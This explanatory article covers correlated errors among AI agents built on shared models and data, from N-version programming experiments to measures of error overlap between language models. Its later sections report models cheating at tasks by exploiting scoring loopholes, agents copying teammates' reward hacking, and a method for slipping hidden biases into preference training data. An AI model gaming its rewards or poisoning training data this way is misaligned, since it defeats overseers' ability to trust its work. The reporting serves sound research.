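# Correlated misjudgment among AI agents built on shared models and training data

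## What it means for AI agents to share a misjudgment

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions towards a goal, such as booking travel, repairing software or watching a border. Most current agents run on large language models, and many agents with different jobs run on the same few models. Correlated misjudgment is these agents' tendency to misread the same situation in the same way at the same time. It undermines the common practice of having one agent check another, and it raises a separate problem when two opponents rely on closely related agents.

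In a hypothetical case, two rival states hold routine military exercises near their shared border every spring. Each government uses an AI agent that monitors the other state's satellite images, rail traffic and radio intercepts and sends a daily estimate of the threat. The governments bought their agents from different contractors, but both contractors started from the same foundation model, a large model trained on broad data that can be used to build many different agents. One spring both armies bring field hospitals forward for a medical drill, and each agent reports that the other side is preparing to attack.

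Suppose each agent makes this kind of mistake about one exercise in ten. If the two agents' mistakes were independent, both governments would receive a false alarm in about 1 spring out of 100, and exactly one of them would in another 18. If the agents always erred together, both governments would receive a false alarm in 10 springs out of 100, and neither would in the rest. So the shared model cuts the number of springs with any false alarm from 19 to 10, but makes springs when both governments receive one ten times as common. Whether the shared model is worse than independent ones depends on whether one frightened government can start a crisis alone or whether it takes two.

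### How an agent is made, and what two agents can have in common

A developer first *pre-trains* a model by adjusting its internal numbers, called weights, until it predicts a vast body of text well. The developer then *fine-tunes* the model, training it further on a smaller set of examples and rewards, which shapes how it follows requests, what it refuses and how it uses software. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, attributes much of the recent competence of agents to fine-tuning, especially with rewards that a computer can check automatically.

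A model on its own only turns input into output. To make an agent, someone adds written instructions, tools (such as a search engine, a database or a mail account) and software that runs the model in a loop. The model plans a step, the software carries it out and feeds the result back, and the model plans the next step.

Two agents can share any of these parts. The two monitoring agents in the example share their pre-training and most of their fine-tuning, have different instructions, and may well buy images from the same satellite company. Agents from competing developers share no weights, but their models may have learned from much of the same text. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) notes that the training data of foundation models overlaps heavily, and that models are increasingly trained on other models' output. A model's *lineage* is the whole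 chain of base model, data, fine-tuning and copying from other models, and it is hard to infer from an agent's brand name.

### Correlated error, shared bias and related terms

A *common-mode failure* occurs when one cause makes several supposedly separate components fail. If two monitoring agents take a faulty satellite image from the same supplier and both raise the alarm, the image is the common cause, even if they run on different models. Such failures become likely under *algorithmic monoculture*, in which many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm or on very similar ones. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan analysed it formally in 2021. In their model, a shared algorithm can leave its users worse off even when it is the most accurate one available.

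A *prior* is the belief an agent holds before it sees the evidence in a case, and it can determine what the agent concludes. Suppose the forward field hospitals are nine times as likely to appear if an attack is coming as if it is not. An agent that first put the chance of attack at 1 in 100 should raise it to about 8 in 100 on seeing them, and one that first put it at 1 in 10 should raise it to an even chance. Both have reasoned correctly from the same evidence, so if two agents learned an exaggerated prior from the same texts, neither will find a flaw in the other's reasoning.

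Correlated error is easy to confuse with shared bias. Two agents have *correlated error* when they are wrong on the same cases more often than independent agents with the same error rates would be. Agents have a *shared bias* when their errors lean, on average, in the same direction. The table shows the difference for two agents that each rate the threat in 100 cases on a five-point scale. Each is wrong in 10 cases, always by one point.

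| Pattern | Errors of each agent | Cases in which both are wrong | Average error of each agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 5 too high, 5 too low | 1 | 0 |
| Shared bias only | 10 too high | 1 | 0.1 points too high |
| Correlated error only | 5 too high, 5 too low | 8, in the same direction | 0 |
| Both | 10 too high | 8 | 0.1 points too high |

If two agents are each wrong in 10 of 100 cases and their errors are independent, both will be wrong in about 1 case. With shared bias only, the agents disagree in 18 of the 19 cases where at least one is wrong, so a person who checks every disagreement will find nearly all the mistakes. With correlated error only, at least one agent is wrong in 12 cases, but they disagree in only 4 of these and agree on a wrong answer in the other 8.

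Averaging over many cases gives a different result, because it cancels out the errors in the third row but not the tilt in the second. Adding more agents with the same tilt does not remove it. Two governments that each receive slightly exaggerated estimates every week have a problem even if their two agents rarely err on the same day.

### Three arrangements of agents

The consequences of shared error depend on how the agents stand to one another.

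In the simplest arrangement, the agents work for the same organisation and check each other. For example, a ministry might have a second agent review the first one's warnings, or take a vote among five agents. Correlated error is bad here because agents that share a blind spot won't catch the mistakes it causes. The ministry can at least do something about this, since it chooses all the models.

Agents on opposing sides, like the two border monitors, are harder to assess. Neither government picks the other's model or necessarily knows which one it is. A shared error can alarm both governments at once. But similar agents might also make each side's conduct easier for the other to predict, and it is an open question whether similarity calms or inflames disputes overall.

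Many agents can also act in one environment with no common owner and often no conflict between them. Hammond and colleagues mention AI assistants that search for better consumer products and switch their users to them, which could end in a run on bank deposits. If most of those assistants ran on one model, more of them might decide to move the money at the same time. Each decision could be sensible by itself, and the damage would come from so many being made at once.

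Reid and colleagues propose a similar classification, but theirs is based on who governs the agents: a single organisation, several organisations under agreed rules, or nobody in particular. In their classification, any one organisation is less able to apply the remedies in each successive category.

### What engineers learned from 27 versions of one program

Software engineers ran into this problem long before language models. In the late 1970s, researchers proposed *N-version programming*, in which several teams write the same program from one specification without talking to each other. The versions run side by side, and the system uses the majority's output. If three versions each fail independently once in a thousand runs, a majority vote fails about three times in a million. By the mid-1980s, the Airbus A310 used a pair of separately written programs to control its slats and flaps,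 and Swedish State Railways used the same idea for signals around Gothenburg.

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. Students at two universities, 9 in Virginia and 18 in California, each wrote a program for a simplified anti-missile system. The program had to read simulated radar points, evaluate 15 mostly geometric conditions and decide whether to launch an interceptor. The students could consult any reference book but could not discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, because a shared set could have removed the same fault from every program. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on one million random inputs. A program failed on an input if any of its 241 output values differed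 from those of a well-tested reference program.

The programs were good. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right on more than 99.9% of inputs. To see whether the failures were independent, Knight and Leveson worked out how often two or more versions should fail on the same input by chance. If version *i* fails with probability pᵢ, the chance that no version fails is

P₀ = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p₂₇).

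Let pᵢ be the chance that version i fails on an input, and P₀ the chance that no version fails. If the versions fail independently, the chance P₁ that exactly one fails is the sum of P₀ × pᵢ / (1 − pᵢ) over all versions, and the chance that two or more fail together is 1 − P₀ − P₁. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) calculates from the published failure rates that one million inputs should produce about 127 joint failures. The experiment produced 1,255, about 100 standard deviations more than expected, and eight versions failed together on two of the inputs.

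The shared faults turned up at both universities, so a common teacher or campus does not explain them. About half of all the faults involved two or more programs. Four programmers, for example, compared the cosines of angles where they should have compared the angles themselves. The two comparisons are equivalent in exact arithmetic but occasionally differ on a computer with limited precision. When checking whether three points lie on a line, more than one programmer forgot that the angle between them can be 180 degrees as well as zero. Knight and Leveson suspected that some parts of a problem are harder than others and lead different people to make mistakes in the same place. How likely a typical solver is to get a given case wrong is now called *item difficulty*.

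Knight and Leveson concluded only that independence failed for this one program, so reliability estimates that assume it may be far too optimistic. Supporters of the method, led by Algirdas Avizienis at UCLA, objected that a more disciplined development process would have removed most of the faults. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson cited a later NASA-led study of 20 programs from four universities, which used a process close to the one the critics favoured and also found that failures were not independent. They added that two programs can fail together through faults that look unrelated in the code, because the same input can trigger both.

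According to the same reply, a single version failed on average about 700 times in a million, and a vote among three failed about 40 times. Voting helped a great deal, but the published failure counts imply that the average for three versions would have been close to 1 in a million if the versions had failed independently.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of students. They gave the original specification to 23 models running in five agent systems and asked each for three versions, one per programming language. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the screening test. On a million inputs, two or more versions failed on the same input 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if versions failed independently. Most of the failures came from one geometric mistake. The specification refers to the smallest circle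 that encloses three points, but many agents computed the circle that passes through all three, which is sometimes larger.

Using programs from different agent systems did not reliably prevent shared failures. Of the 158 cross-system pairs in which both programs failed at least once, 87 had two programs that failed on exactly the same inputs. Even so, a vote among three programs cut the average number of failures per million from 387 to 131, and the worst trio failed 419 times, compared with 10,469 times for the worst single program.

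The experiment cannot show whether the models' common training data caused their shared errors. It covers one specification, with one program per combination of agent system, model and language, and Ron and colleagues list both the shared specification and the shared training text as possible causes. The students of 1986 had no foundation model in common, and they also made errors in the geometry of three points. Some overlap between AI agents would therefore appear even if their lineages were entirely separate, and it is harder to establish how much a common lineage adds.

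### How researchers state the risk for AI agents

Hammond and colleagues, writing for the Cooperative AI Foundation, note that leading models cost so much to train that few organisations can make them. If that continues, they argue, a very large number of agents will run on a small number of similar models and inherit the same failure modes, security holes and biases. Overlap in training data makes this worse. They also note that newer developers had recently produced strong models much more cheaply, which could allow more organisations to make them. But more developers would help only to the extent that their models have different lineages, and a new model trained on an older model's output is less independent than it appears.

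Their report also warns that safety-testing one agent in isolation can miss the risk that agents with the same training will fail together, or even collude. In military use, it says, AI command systems could cause rapid, unintended escalation if they are unreliable or prone to conflict, but an agent facing a near copy of itself might hold back from aggression, reasoning that the copy will probably make the same choice. These points are arguments, and the passage on correlated failure doesn't measure how often agents fail together.

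The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with guidance from experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations, is more reserved. It says that agents with the same base model or tools may fail in correlated ways, and that the risk may grow as multi-agent systems become more common. But it adds that empirical evidence of such failures in deployed systems "remains limited".

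How reassuring that is depends on how hard anyone has looked. Bengio and colleagues themselves describe systematic evaluations of agent reliability as scarce and unstandardised. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) use the term "monoculture collapse" for when agents on similar models prove vulnerable to the same inputs. In *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, an earlier report for Australian organisations, they also caution that tests of single agents may not reveal it. A joint failure across two companies or two governments is discovered only if someone compares their records.

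By August 2026, Reid and colleagues had listed model monoculture among the risk factors with the strongest current evidence for agents inside one organisation. But the main measurement they cite comes from comparing different models' wrong answers on test questions. This is evidence about the models people use to build agents, and only indirectly about agents at work.

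## How far the errors of different models overlap

The comparison of wrong answers that Reid and colleagues cite is one of several measurements of how much different models' errors overlap. Researchers have used at least four methods, and the results range from strong overlap to almost none, sometimes for the same models. Most of the data comes from tests with an answer key, because counting errors requires knowing the right answers.

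### Agreement when both models are wrong

If two good models take the same multiple-choice test, they will agree on most questions because both are right, so a measure of shared error has to exclude that agreement. The simplest way is to take only the questions both models got wrong and measure how often they chose the same wrong option.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used published answers from two leaderboards to measure how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. The leaderboard from Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly available models, had answers from 349 models to 12,032 questions, most of them with ten options. Stanford University's HELM leaderboard had answers from 71 models to 14,042 questions with four options each. If models picked at random among the wrong options, they would agree 12.7% of the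 time in the Hugging Face data and a third of the time in HELM. The actual averages were 42.3% and 60%. Every pair of models in the Hugging Face data agreed more often than chance, as did 97.5% of the pairs in HELM.

Some pairs of models made nearly identical errors. When two of Meta's Llama models, one of which extends the other's family to images, were both wrong, they gave the same answer 97% of the time. A model from Google and one from the company Writer matched on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, and Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement that the two were related. A match that close probably means the models have a common origin, and a customer who bought both for diversity would have had no way of knowing that.

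The third dataset was closer to everyday use. Kim and colleagues had 20 models rate how well 60 résumés fitted 30 job descriptions, and rated 450 of the pairings by hand. They then measured how strongly the models' departures from the human ratings correlated. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, the correlation was about 0.65. Errors in the human ratings may account for part of that. If a human rated a résumé too harshly, every model that rated it fairly would seem to err in the same direction.

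Kim and colleagues used a regression to find out which pairs of models overlap most. It estimates how much each feature of a pair adds to the overlap when the others stay the same. The last row of the table shows the sum of the regression's three coefficients for accuracy.

| Feature of the pair | Hugging Face | HELM | Résumés |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same company | +0.066 | +0.022 | +0.021 (may be chance) |
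| Same base architecture | +0.076 | no data | no data |
| Both models one standard deviation more accurate than average | +0.050 | +0.135 | +0.086 |

On HELM, which consists largely of commercial models, accuracy matters about six times as much as a shared developer in predicting how much two models' errors overlap. In the Hugging Face data, a shared developer or architecture matters somewhat more than accuracy. In all three datasets, the more accurate two models are, the more similar their errors are, even if the models come from different companies. Kim and colleagues take this as a sign that models' errors converge as the models improve.

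The same result has a less worrying interpretation. Some wrong options are more plausible than others, and a strong model may reject all but the most plausible one. Two strong models would then choose the same wrong answer when both err, even if they had nothing in common except competence. A faulty answer key would have a similar effect, since every model that gave the true answer would be marked as making the same mistake. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure treats all wrong answers alike and ignores that some questions are harder.

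The measure also leaves out how often the two models are wrong together. Two models score 100% if they both fail on only one question in a thousand and give the same wrong answer to it. If they both fail on a third of the questions and give the same wrong answer to half of those, they score only 50%, but they are far more dangerous as a pair because they share a wrong answer on one question in six.

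In a hiring simulation in the same paper, each firm interviews the quarter of applicants that its model ranks highest. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, about 0.3% would get no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Some of these people were presumably unsuited to the job, so not all of the gap is due to error, but using many different models clearly did not give applicants many independent chances.

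### Correlated errors in forecasts

The error in a forecast has a size and a direction, unlike a wrong answer on a multiple-choice test, so forecasts are closer to what a threat-monitoring agent produces. If a model gives an event a 70% chance, its *signed error* is +0.7 if the event does not happen and −0.3 if it does.

In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) compared the signed errors of three older models, OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, on 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting website Metaculus. The correlations between pairs of models were 0.74, 0.75 and 0.82, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Spiro concludes that the three models amount to "a single oracle with noise".

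That conclusion is too strong, because the measure produces a high correlation even for forecasters who have nothing in common. The outcome of each event enters both forecasters' errors. When an event happens, neither error can be positive, and when it does not happen, neither can be negative. Imagine two people who type random numbers between 0 and 1 without reading the questions. If half the events happen, the outcome contributes a variance of 1/4 to each person's errors and the random number contributes 1/12. Their errors therefore correlate at

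(1/4) / (1/4 + 1/12) = 0.75.

The three models forecast much better than random guessing and may well misread events in similar ways, but a correlation of 0.77 does not establish that they do. Calculating the correlation separately for events that happened and events that did not would remove the contribution of the outcome. Spiro instead compares the 0.77 with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters from earlier research. That comparison is fair only if the earlier research used the same kind of question and the same formula.

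A correlation also leaves out shared bias, because calculating it involves subtracting each model's average error. Spiro reports these averages separately, and they may be the more useful finding. All three models overestimated the chance that events would happen, GPT-4o by 12 percentage points, Claude by 7 and Gemini by 14. If the same bias extended to questions such as whether a neighbour will attack, two governments using models from different suppliers would both receive exaggerated warnings.

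The models answered in 2025, but some of the events dated from as early as 2019, so the training text may have contained the outcomes. Spiro flagged a question as probably leaked if all three models were right and more than 95% confident. This flagged 154 of the 568 questions (27.1%). Removing them barely changed the average correlation, which rose from 0.77 to 0.78. The filter would miss any outcome that only one or two of the models had seen.

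Spiro then tested whether the models' errors had spread to human forecasters. For 179 questions that were open when OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, Spiro compared the Metaculus crowd's forecasts shortly before the launch with its forecasts the following February. The crowd had moved slightly towards what the models would later predict. But it had also moved towards the truth, and after accounting for that, Spiro found no clear influence from the models. The test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one it estimated, so it can't rule out that some errors had spread to the crowd.

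A final comparison measured how closely people's biases matched the models' across five topics. Before ChatGPT, the correlation was 0.87. Both overestimated the chance of technological events by about 25 percentage points, for example. After ChatGPT, the correlation fell to −0.28, though it would be expected to rise if people were copying the models. Spiro suggests that the models learned existing human biases from their training text. That is plausible, but each correlation rests on five data points, so the change could easily be chance.

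### Agreement beyond chance

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, proposed a measure that uses all the questions in a test, including those that one or both models got right. They call it *chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement*, or CAPA:

CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Chance agreement is what two independent models would reach with the same accuracies. If the models are right with probabilities a₁ and a₂, and each question has n options, it equals

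a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂) / (n − 1).

Suppose two models each answer 80 of 100 four-option questions correctly. If the models were independent, they would both be right on 64 questions and both be wrong on 4, and they would choose the same wrong option on about a third of those 4, so they would agree on about 65.3 questions. If they actually agree on 83, CAPA is (0.83 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653), or about 0.51. A score of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 is the maximum.

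An older measure, error consistency, records only whether each model was right or wrong, so two models that make different mistakes on a question count as agreeing. CAPA, a newer measure, counts different mistakes as disagreement. It can also use the probabilities that each model assigns to the options. On a question with two options, if one model gives the first option a probability of 51% and another gives it 49%, their top choices differ but their probabilities are almost the same.

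Goel and colleagues calculated CAPA for 130 models on two sets of difficult questions. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models in its group from other developers. More capable models had higher CAPA scores, which agrees with what Kim and colleagues found. Goel and colleagues separately tested how this affects models that judge or train one another.

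CAPA has two weaknesses as a measure of shared error. It rises when models succeed on the same questions as well as when they fail on the same ones, and its estimate of chance agreement assumes that a model is equally likely to be right on every question. Goel and colleagues found only slightly more similarity on harder questions, so they doubt that difficulty explains why similarity rises with capability. That finding doesn't settle how much of the overlap at any one level of capability comes from some questions being harder than others.

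### Why independent models fail together on hard cases

The main objection to all these measurements predates language models. In January 1985, a year before Knight and Leveson published their experiment with 27 programs, NASA researchers Eckhardt and Lee (1985) showed mathematically in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* that separately written programs should fail together more often than independence predicts. They assumed only that the programs are a random sample of all those that developers might have written, and that some inputs cause more programs to fail than others.

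Let θ(x) be the share of all possible programs that fail on input x, which is the difficulty of that input. Pick two programs at random. On any particular input, the choice of one program has no influence on the other, so both fail with probability θ(x)². The overall chance of a joint failure is the average of this square across inputs, written E[θ²]. The variance of any quantity is the average of its square minus the square of its average, so

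P(both fail) = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

The first term is the average failure rate squared, which is the rate of joint failure if failures are independent. The second is the variance of difficulty across inputs. Since a variance can't be negative, independence is the most optimistic case in this model, and it holds only if every input is equally hard. Eckhardt and Lee derived this result without assuming a common teacher, shared code or copied mistakes.

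The same reasoning applies to AI models. For example, two unrelated models might judge the same 100 cases, of which 80 are easy and 20 are hard.

| | Cases | Chance that a model errs | Expected cases in which both err |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 80 | 5% | 0.2 |
| Hard | 20 | 60% | 7.2 |
| All | 100 | 16% on average | 7.4 |

Each model is wrong 16% of the time. If their errors were independent across all cases, both would be wrong in 0.16 × 0.16, or 2.6%, of cases. They are in fact both wrong in 7.4%, and the difference of 4.8 percentage points is the variance of difficulty. When one model is wrong, the chance that the other is wrong too is 46%. On yes-or-no questions, these two unrelated models would have an error correlation and a CAPA score of 0.36. Adding more models would not help much. On the hard cases, a majority vote among three such models would be wrong 65% of the time, slightly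 more often than a single model.

So a positive score on any of the measures described so far could come entirely from hard cases. To find out whether models' errors overlap for any other reason, researchers have to estimate how hard each case is and remove the effect of difficulty.

### What remains after removing difficulty

The usual tool for this comes from the design of school and psychological tests. *Item response theory* assigns each test-taker an ability and each question a difficulty, and estimates both from the pattern of right and wrong answers. In the version that Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, applied to language models, the probability that model j gets item i right is

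Φ(aᵢθⱼ + dᵢ).

Here θⱼ is the model's ability (Eckhardt and Lee use θ for difficulty), dᵢ is the item's easiness, and aᵢ reflects how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones. The function Φ turns the result into a probability. The residual is the model's actual outcome minus this probability, so it is positive if the model did better than expected. If two models' residuals still correlate, the models have something in common that ability and difficulty do not explain.

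Jo and colleagues applied this to slightly larger versions of the two leaderboards that Kim and colleagues had used. (Nikhil Garg is an author of both papers.) When they treated all items as equally difficult, the models appeared strongly correlated, as before. When they let difficulty vary, most of the correlation disappeared, and for some pairs it became slightly negative.

The same paper explains why this result doesn't show that the models were never very alike. The method has no independent measure of difficulty and rates a question as hard if many of the models in the pool get it wrong. If ten exact copies of one model all fail the same 20 questions out of 100, the fitted difficulties will make those 20 questions nearly impossible and the other 80 trivial. The residuals will then be close to zero, and the ten copies will seem to have nothing in common.

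Jo and colleagues demonstrated the effect with real models. When they fitted the method to OpenAI's models alone, the remaining correlation was no more than noise. As they added other developers' models, the correlation among the OpenAI models reappeared, because the added models correctly answered some questions that the OpenAI models all failed. The same thing happened with 40 closely related programs that predicted people's incomes. Shared errors are therefore hardest to detect when all the models being compared make them.

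The method discounts shared errors further by treating each answer option as a separate item with its own difficulty. If almost every model chooses the same wrong option, the method rates that option as hard to reject. A misconception that all the models learned from the same books would then count as a feature of the question.

Jo and colleagues also proved that a sufficiently flexible baseline can explain any pattern of agreement. Anyone measuring overlap therefore has to decide in advance which kinds of agreement to treat as ordinary, and Jo and colleagues recommend trying several reasonable baselines. For HELM, they could not tell whether the models were independent or were uniform in a way that the pool is too narrow to reveal. In the Hugging Face data, which covers a wider range of models, they found two clusters that matched neither overall accuracy nor skill in particular subjects.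 The clusters corresponded better to the models' families and contributors, so they concluded that there is some monoculture in that group.

A more recent analysis, *When Do Diverse Models Fail Together?* (Zinner, 2026), seems to point towards independence. It used past answers from 395 models to 27,842 questions. The median CAPA score was 0.498, and the median correlation after adjusting for difficulty was −0.018. The study is a working paper from Future Shock, a small newsletter and research site, and lists a "Beacon Bot" as co-author. Outsiders cannot repeat the full analysis with its public data.

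CAPA and a residual correlation are different quantities, so the two medians are less contradictory than they look, and the drop from one to the other does not measure the effect of difficulty. The second median is also weaker evidence than it seems. It covers only about 4% of the possible pairs of models, because the rest had too few questions in common. In addition, when researchers estimate difficulty from the same models' answers, the fit makes the predicted number of correct answers to each question roughly match the actual number. On every question, the models that did better than predicted therefore roughly cancel out those that did worse. As a result, the average correlation across all pairs must be close to zero or slightly below, even if every model shares the same misconceptions. The method can find groups of models that resemble each other more than they resemble the rest, but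 not an error common to the whole pool.

Zinner looked for such groups and found that they bore almost no relation to the developers' names, at least among the 127 models that could be compared this way. In a separate test of ten commercially available models on 1,500 new questions, a small positive dependence between different model families remained after the adjustment, estimated at 0.068 (uncertainty range 0.039 to 0.093).

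Difficulty probably explains much of the overlap that Kim, Goel and their colleagues reported. The share it explains is unknown because it depends on what counts as difficulty, and most information about difficulty has so far come from the models themselves.

### Why the cause matters

A joint failure does the same damage whatever its cause. If two border-monitoring agents both mistake a medical drill for an invasion, both governments receive a false alarm, whether or not the case was a hard one. The right measure of how often this will happen is the total rate of joint errors, with nothing subtracted for case difficulty or any other cause.

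The best way to reduce joint errors depends on what causes them. In the example of 100 cases, suppose two real agents are each wrong 16% of the time and both wrong in 10 cases. Chance accounts for 2.6 of these joint errors, varying difficulty for another 4.8, and whatever else the agents have in common, such as their lineage, for the remaining 2.6. Replacing one agent with an unrelated one of the same quality would prevent only those last 2.6. Recognising the 20 hard cases and handling them differently could prevent most of the rest.

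In the case of the two border monitors, the forward field hospitals might mislead any observer who has only satellite images. If so, a different model would not help, but another source of information might. Or the hospitals might mislead only models that learned from the same accounts of past invasions, and a model with different training would recognize the drill. If every available model has learned from those accounts, comparing models won't show which explanation is right. Human analysts could provide an outside reference, though an imperfect one if, as Spiro suspects, the models learned their biases from people.

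### Open-ended answers and conduct

Many of the judgments agents make have no answer key. An agent might word a diplomatic protest, list possible explanations for a troop movement or suggest a response. Researchers can't count errors here, but they can check whether different models come up with the same ideas.

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, gave more than 70 models 100 open-ended requests taken from real conversations with chatbots, and collected 50 responses to each request from every model. They compared the responses using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar meanings. The average similarity between responses from two different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, where 1 is the maximum. Two models from Alibaba's Qwen series wrote identical mottos for a self-help page. When asked for a metaphor about time, 25 models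 mostly described it as a river or a weaver.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that these scores need a better baseline. Jiang and colleagues had used responses to unrelated requests as a reference point, and those score only 0.1 to 0.2. But two answers to the same request will share a topic, vocabulary and format even if their ideas differ. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore looked at pairs of answers to the same request that expressed different ideas. Between 20% and 32% of those pairs scored above 0.8, a level that Jiang and colleagues had treated as a sign of convergence. The pairs in the original study passed that level two to three times as often, so some resemblance remains beyond this baseline.

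Schaeffer and colleagues also repeated the metaphor test with 15 newer models. They found many more than two ideas, but 80.5% of the responses still included the river. Time was one of the least varied of the 12 subjects they tried, and rewording the request made the responses more diverse. Neither team collected human answers to the same requests, so nobody knows whether 80% is unusual. Rivers are a common image for time in human writing too.

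Models can write alike and still act very differently. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published test results on how often 20 models cheat at ordinary tasks, for example by exploiting a loophole in the scoring. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the share of runs in which each model cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on the tracker, gives figures of 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9% for SpaceXAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

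These rates don't show whether models cheat in the same scenarios, but they limit how often two models can both cheat. For GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash, the limit is 0.8% of runs. Whatever leads models to the same wrong answers on tests has not made them equally willing to cheat. The three Google models also differ from one another far more than Astra differs from Claude Fable, so a shared developer is a poor predictor of how often models cheat.

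Differences between models' errors may shrink once agents can see each other's work. Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with six leading models in which agents could read a shared record of their teammates' submissions (*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*). Agents that rarely cheated when working alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate do it. When the record showed that the cheat had succeeded, 94% of them cheated too.

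## Where shared errors come from and what sets them off together

Two agents can acquire the same error at several stages from pretraining to deployment. Their models may have been trained on the same web pages, similar human ratings, or another model's answers, built from the same starting weights, or tuned to rank well on the same leaderboard. Experiments have tested some of these routes directly, while for others researchers have inferred the cause from errors the models share. Two agents with the same weakness fail together only if something exposes it in both at once.

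### The same web text

Developers train their models on overlapping collections of text, so a mistake that many web pages repeat may end up in every model trained on those pages. Testing this directly would require training large models from scratch with and without the mistaken pages, which is expensive. It is cheaper to look for mistakes that competing companies' models share.

*The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (Fukui, 2026) tested Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4o, Grok-3-mini and DeepSeek-V3 on 3,000 yes-or-no questions about 300 writing systems, such as whether a script runs from right to left and whether it is used for religion. The models were right between 74.5% and 81.5% of the time. All four were wrong on 172 questions, compared with about 5 expected if their errors had been independent.

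Some of the gap must come from obscure scripts being hard for every model, but ignorance can explain only so many shared errors on yes-or-no questions. A model that guesses blindly is wrong half the time, so four models guessing independently are all wrong on about 1 question in 16. Even if every error came from a blind guess, and the models guessed on the same questions as often as their error rates allow, all four would be wrong on only about 70 of the 3,000. So for many of the 172 questions all four got wrong, either something led the models to the same wrong answer or the answer key is mistaken.

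There are signs of both. In 137 of the 172 cases, the models answered yes when the answer in the key was no, and 75 of those concerned religion. Fukui argues that the models assume an unfamiliar script is religious because the web has plenty of text about the sacred uses of well-known scripts, such as Hebrew, and little about the everyday uses of obscure ones. All four models called Thaana, the script of the Maldives, religious, though according to Fukui it developed for administrative use.

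But Fukui accepts that historians could reasonably disagree about which scripts count as religious. Excluding that question leaves 97 unanimous errors, and some of those look doubtful too. Under the answer key, the models are wrong to say that three ancient Egyptian scripts, hieroglyphs, hieratic and demotic, run from right to left. Hieroglyphs did vary in direction, but Egyptologists usually describe hieratic and demotic as right-to-left.

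Fukui also reports correlations of 0.85 to 0.98 between the models' tendencies to report features that a script lacks or miss features that it has. These figures probably overstate how similar the models are. They are based on ten features, and Fukui subtracts the same baseline from every model's error rate before comparing them, which by itself makes the results more alike. The raw error rates agree less closely.

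Fukui infers that the shared errors come from the training text because four separate companies built the models. But later training could have taught all the models to say yes when unsure, or some could have learned from another model's answers. Asking the same questions of versions that had only been through pre-training would help separate these explanations.

### Similar preference training

After pre-training, most developers use *preference training*. People, or another model, compare two answers to the same request, and the developer trains its model to produce answers more like the preferred one. If raters for different companies all favour confident or flattering answers, those companies' models could all learn to give such answers.

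Experiments have shown that a set of comparisons can carry a bias that a reader would not notice. One method, *logit-linear selection*, which Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, describe and test, starts from an existing collection of comparisons. Researchers choose an instruction that would bias a model, such as "You love owls". For each comparison they calculate how far the instruction shifts a model towards the answer that the raters preferred:

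w = [log π(r⁺ | p, s) − log π(r⁻ | p, s)] − [log π(r⁺ | p) − log π(r⁻ | p)].

Here p is the request, s is the biasing instruction, r⁺ and r⁻ are the preferred and rejected answers, and π is the probability the model assigns to an answer. If the preferred answer is twice as likely as the rejected one without the instruction, and three times as likely with it, w is log 1.5, or about 0.41. The researchers keep the comparisons with the highest scores and train a second model on them, without the instruction. The second model can acquire the bias even though the researchers add no new answers.

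Preference training usually includes a penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point. Feng and colleagues found that unwanted traits did not transfer when this penalty was weak and transferred more as the penalty grew stronger, although one might expect a model that changes less to pick up fewer of them.

So two developers who train on the same comparisons could give their models the same hidden bias. Whether this has happened to commercial models is unknown. The experimenters deliberately selected comparisons to carry a bias, and an accidental bias in ordinary ratings might be much weaker.

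### A shared base model

When several companies fine-tune the same base model, each product inherits the errors that fine-tuning doesn't correct. It is hard to say how many errors remain. In a regression that accounted for accuracy, Kim and colleagues found that errors overlapped more between models with the same architecture, but such models often also share training data.

A common starting point can also make two models respond in the same way to later training. The best evidence for this comes from experiments in which one model learns from another.

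### Training on another model's output

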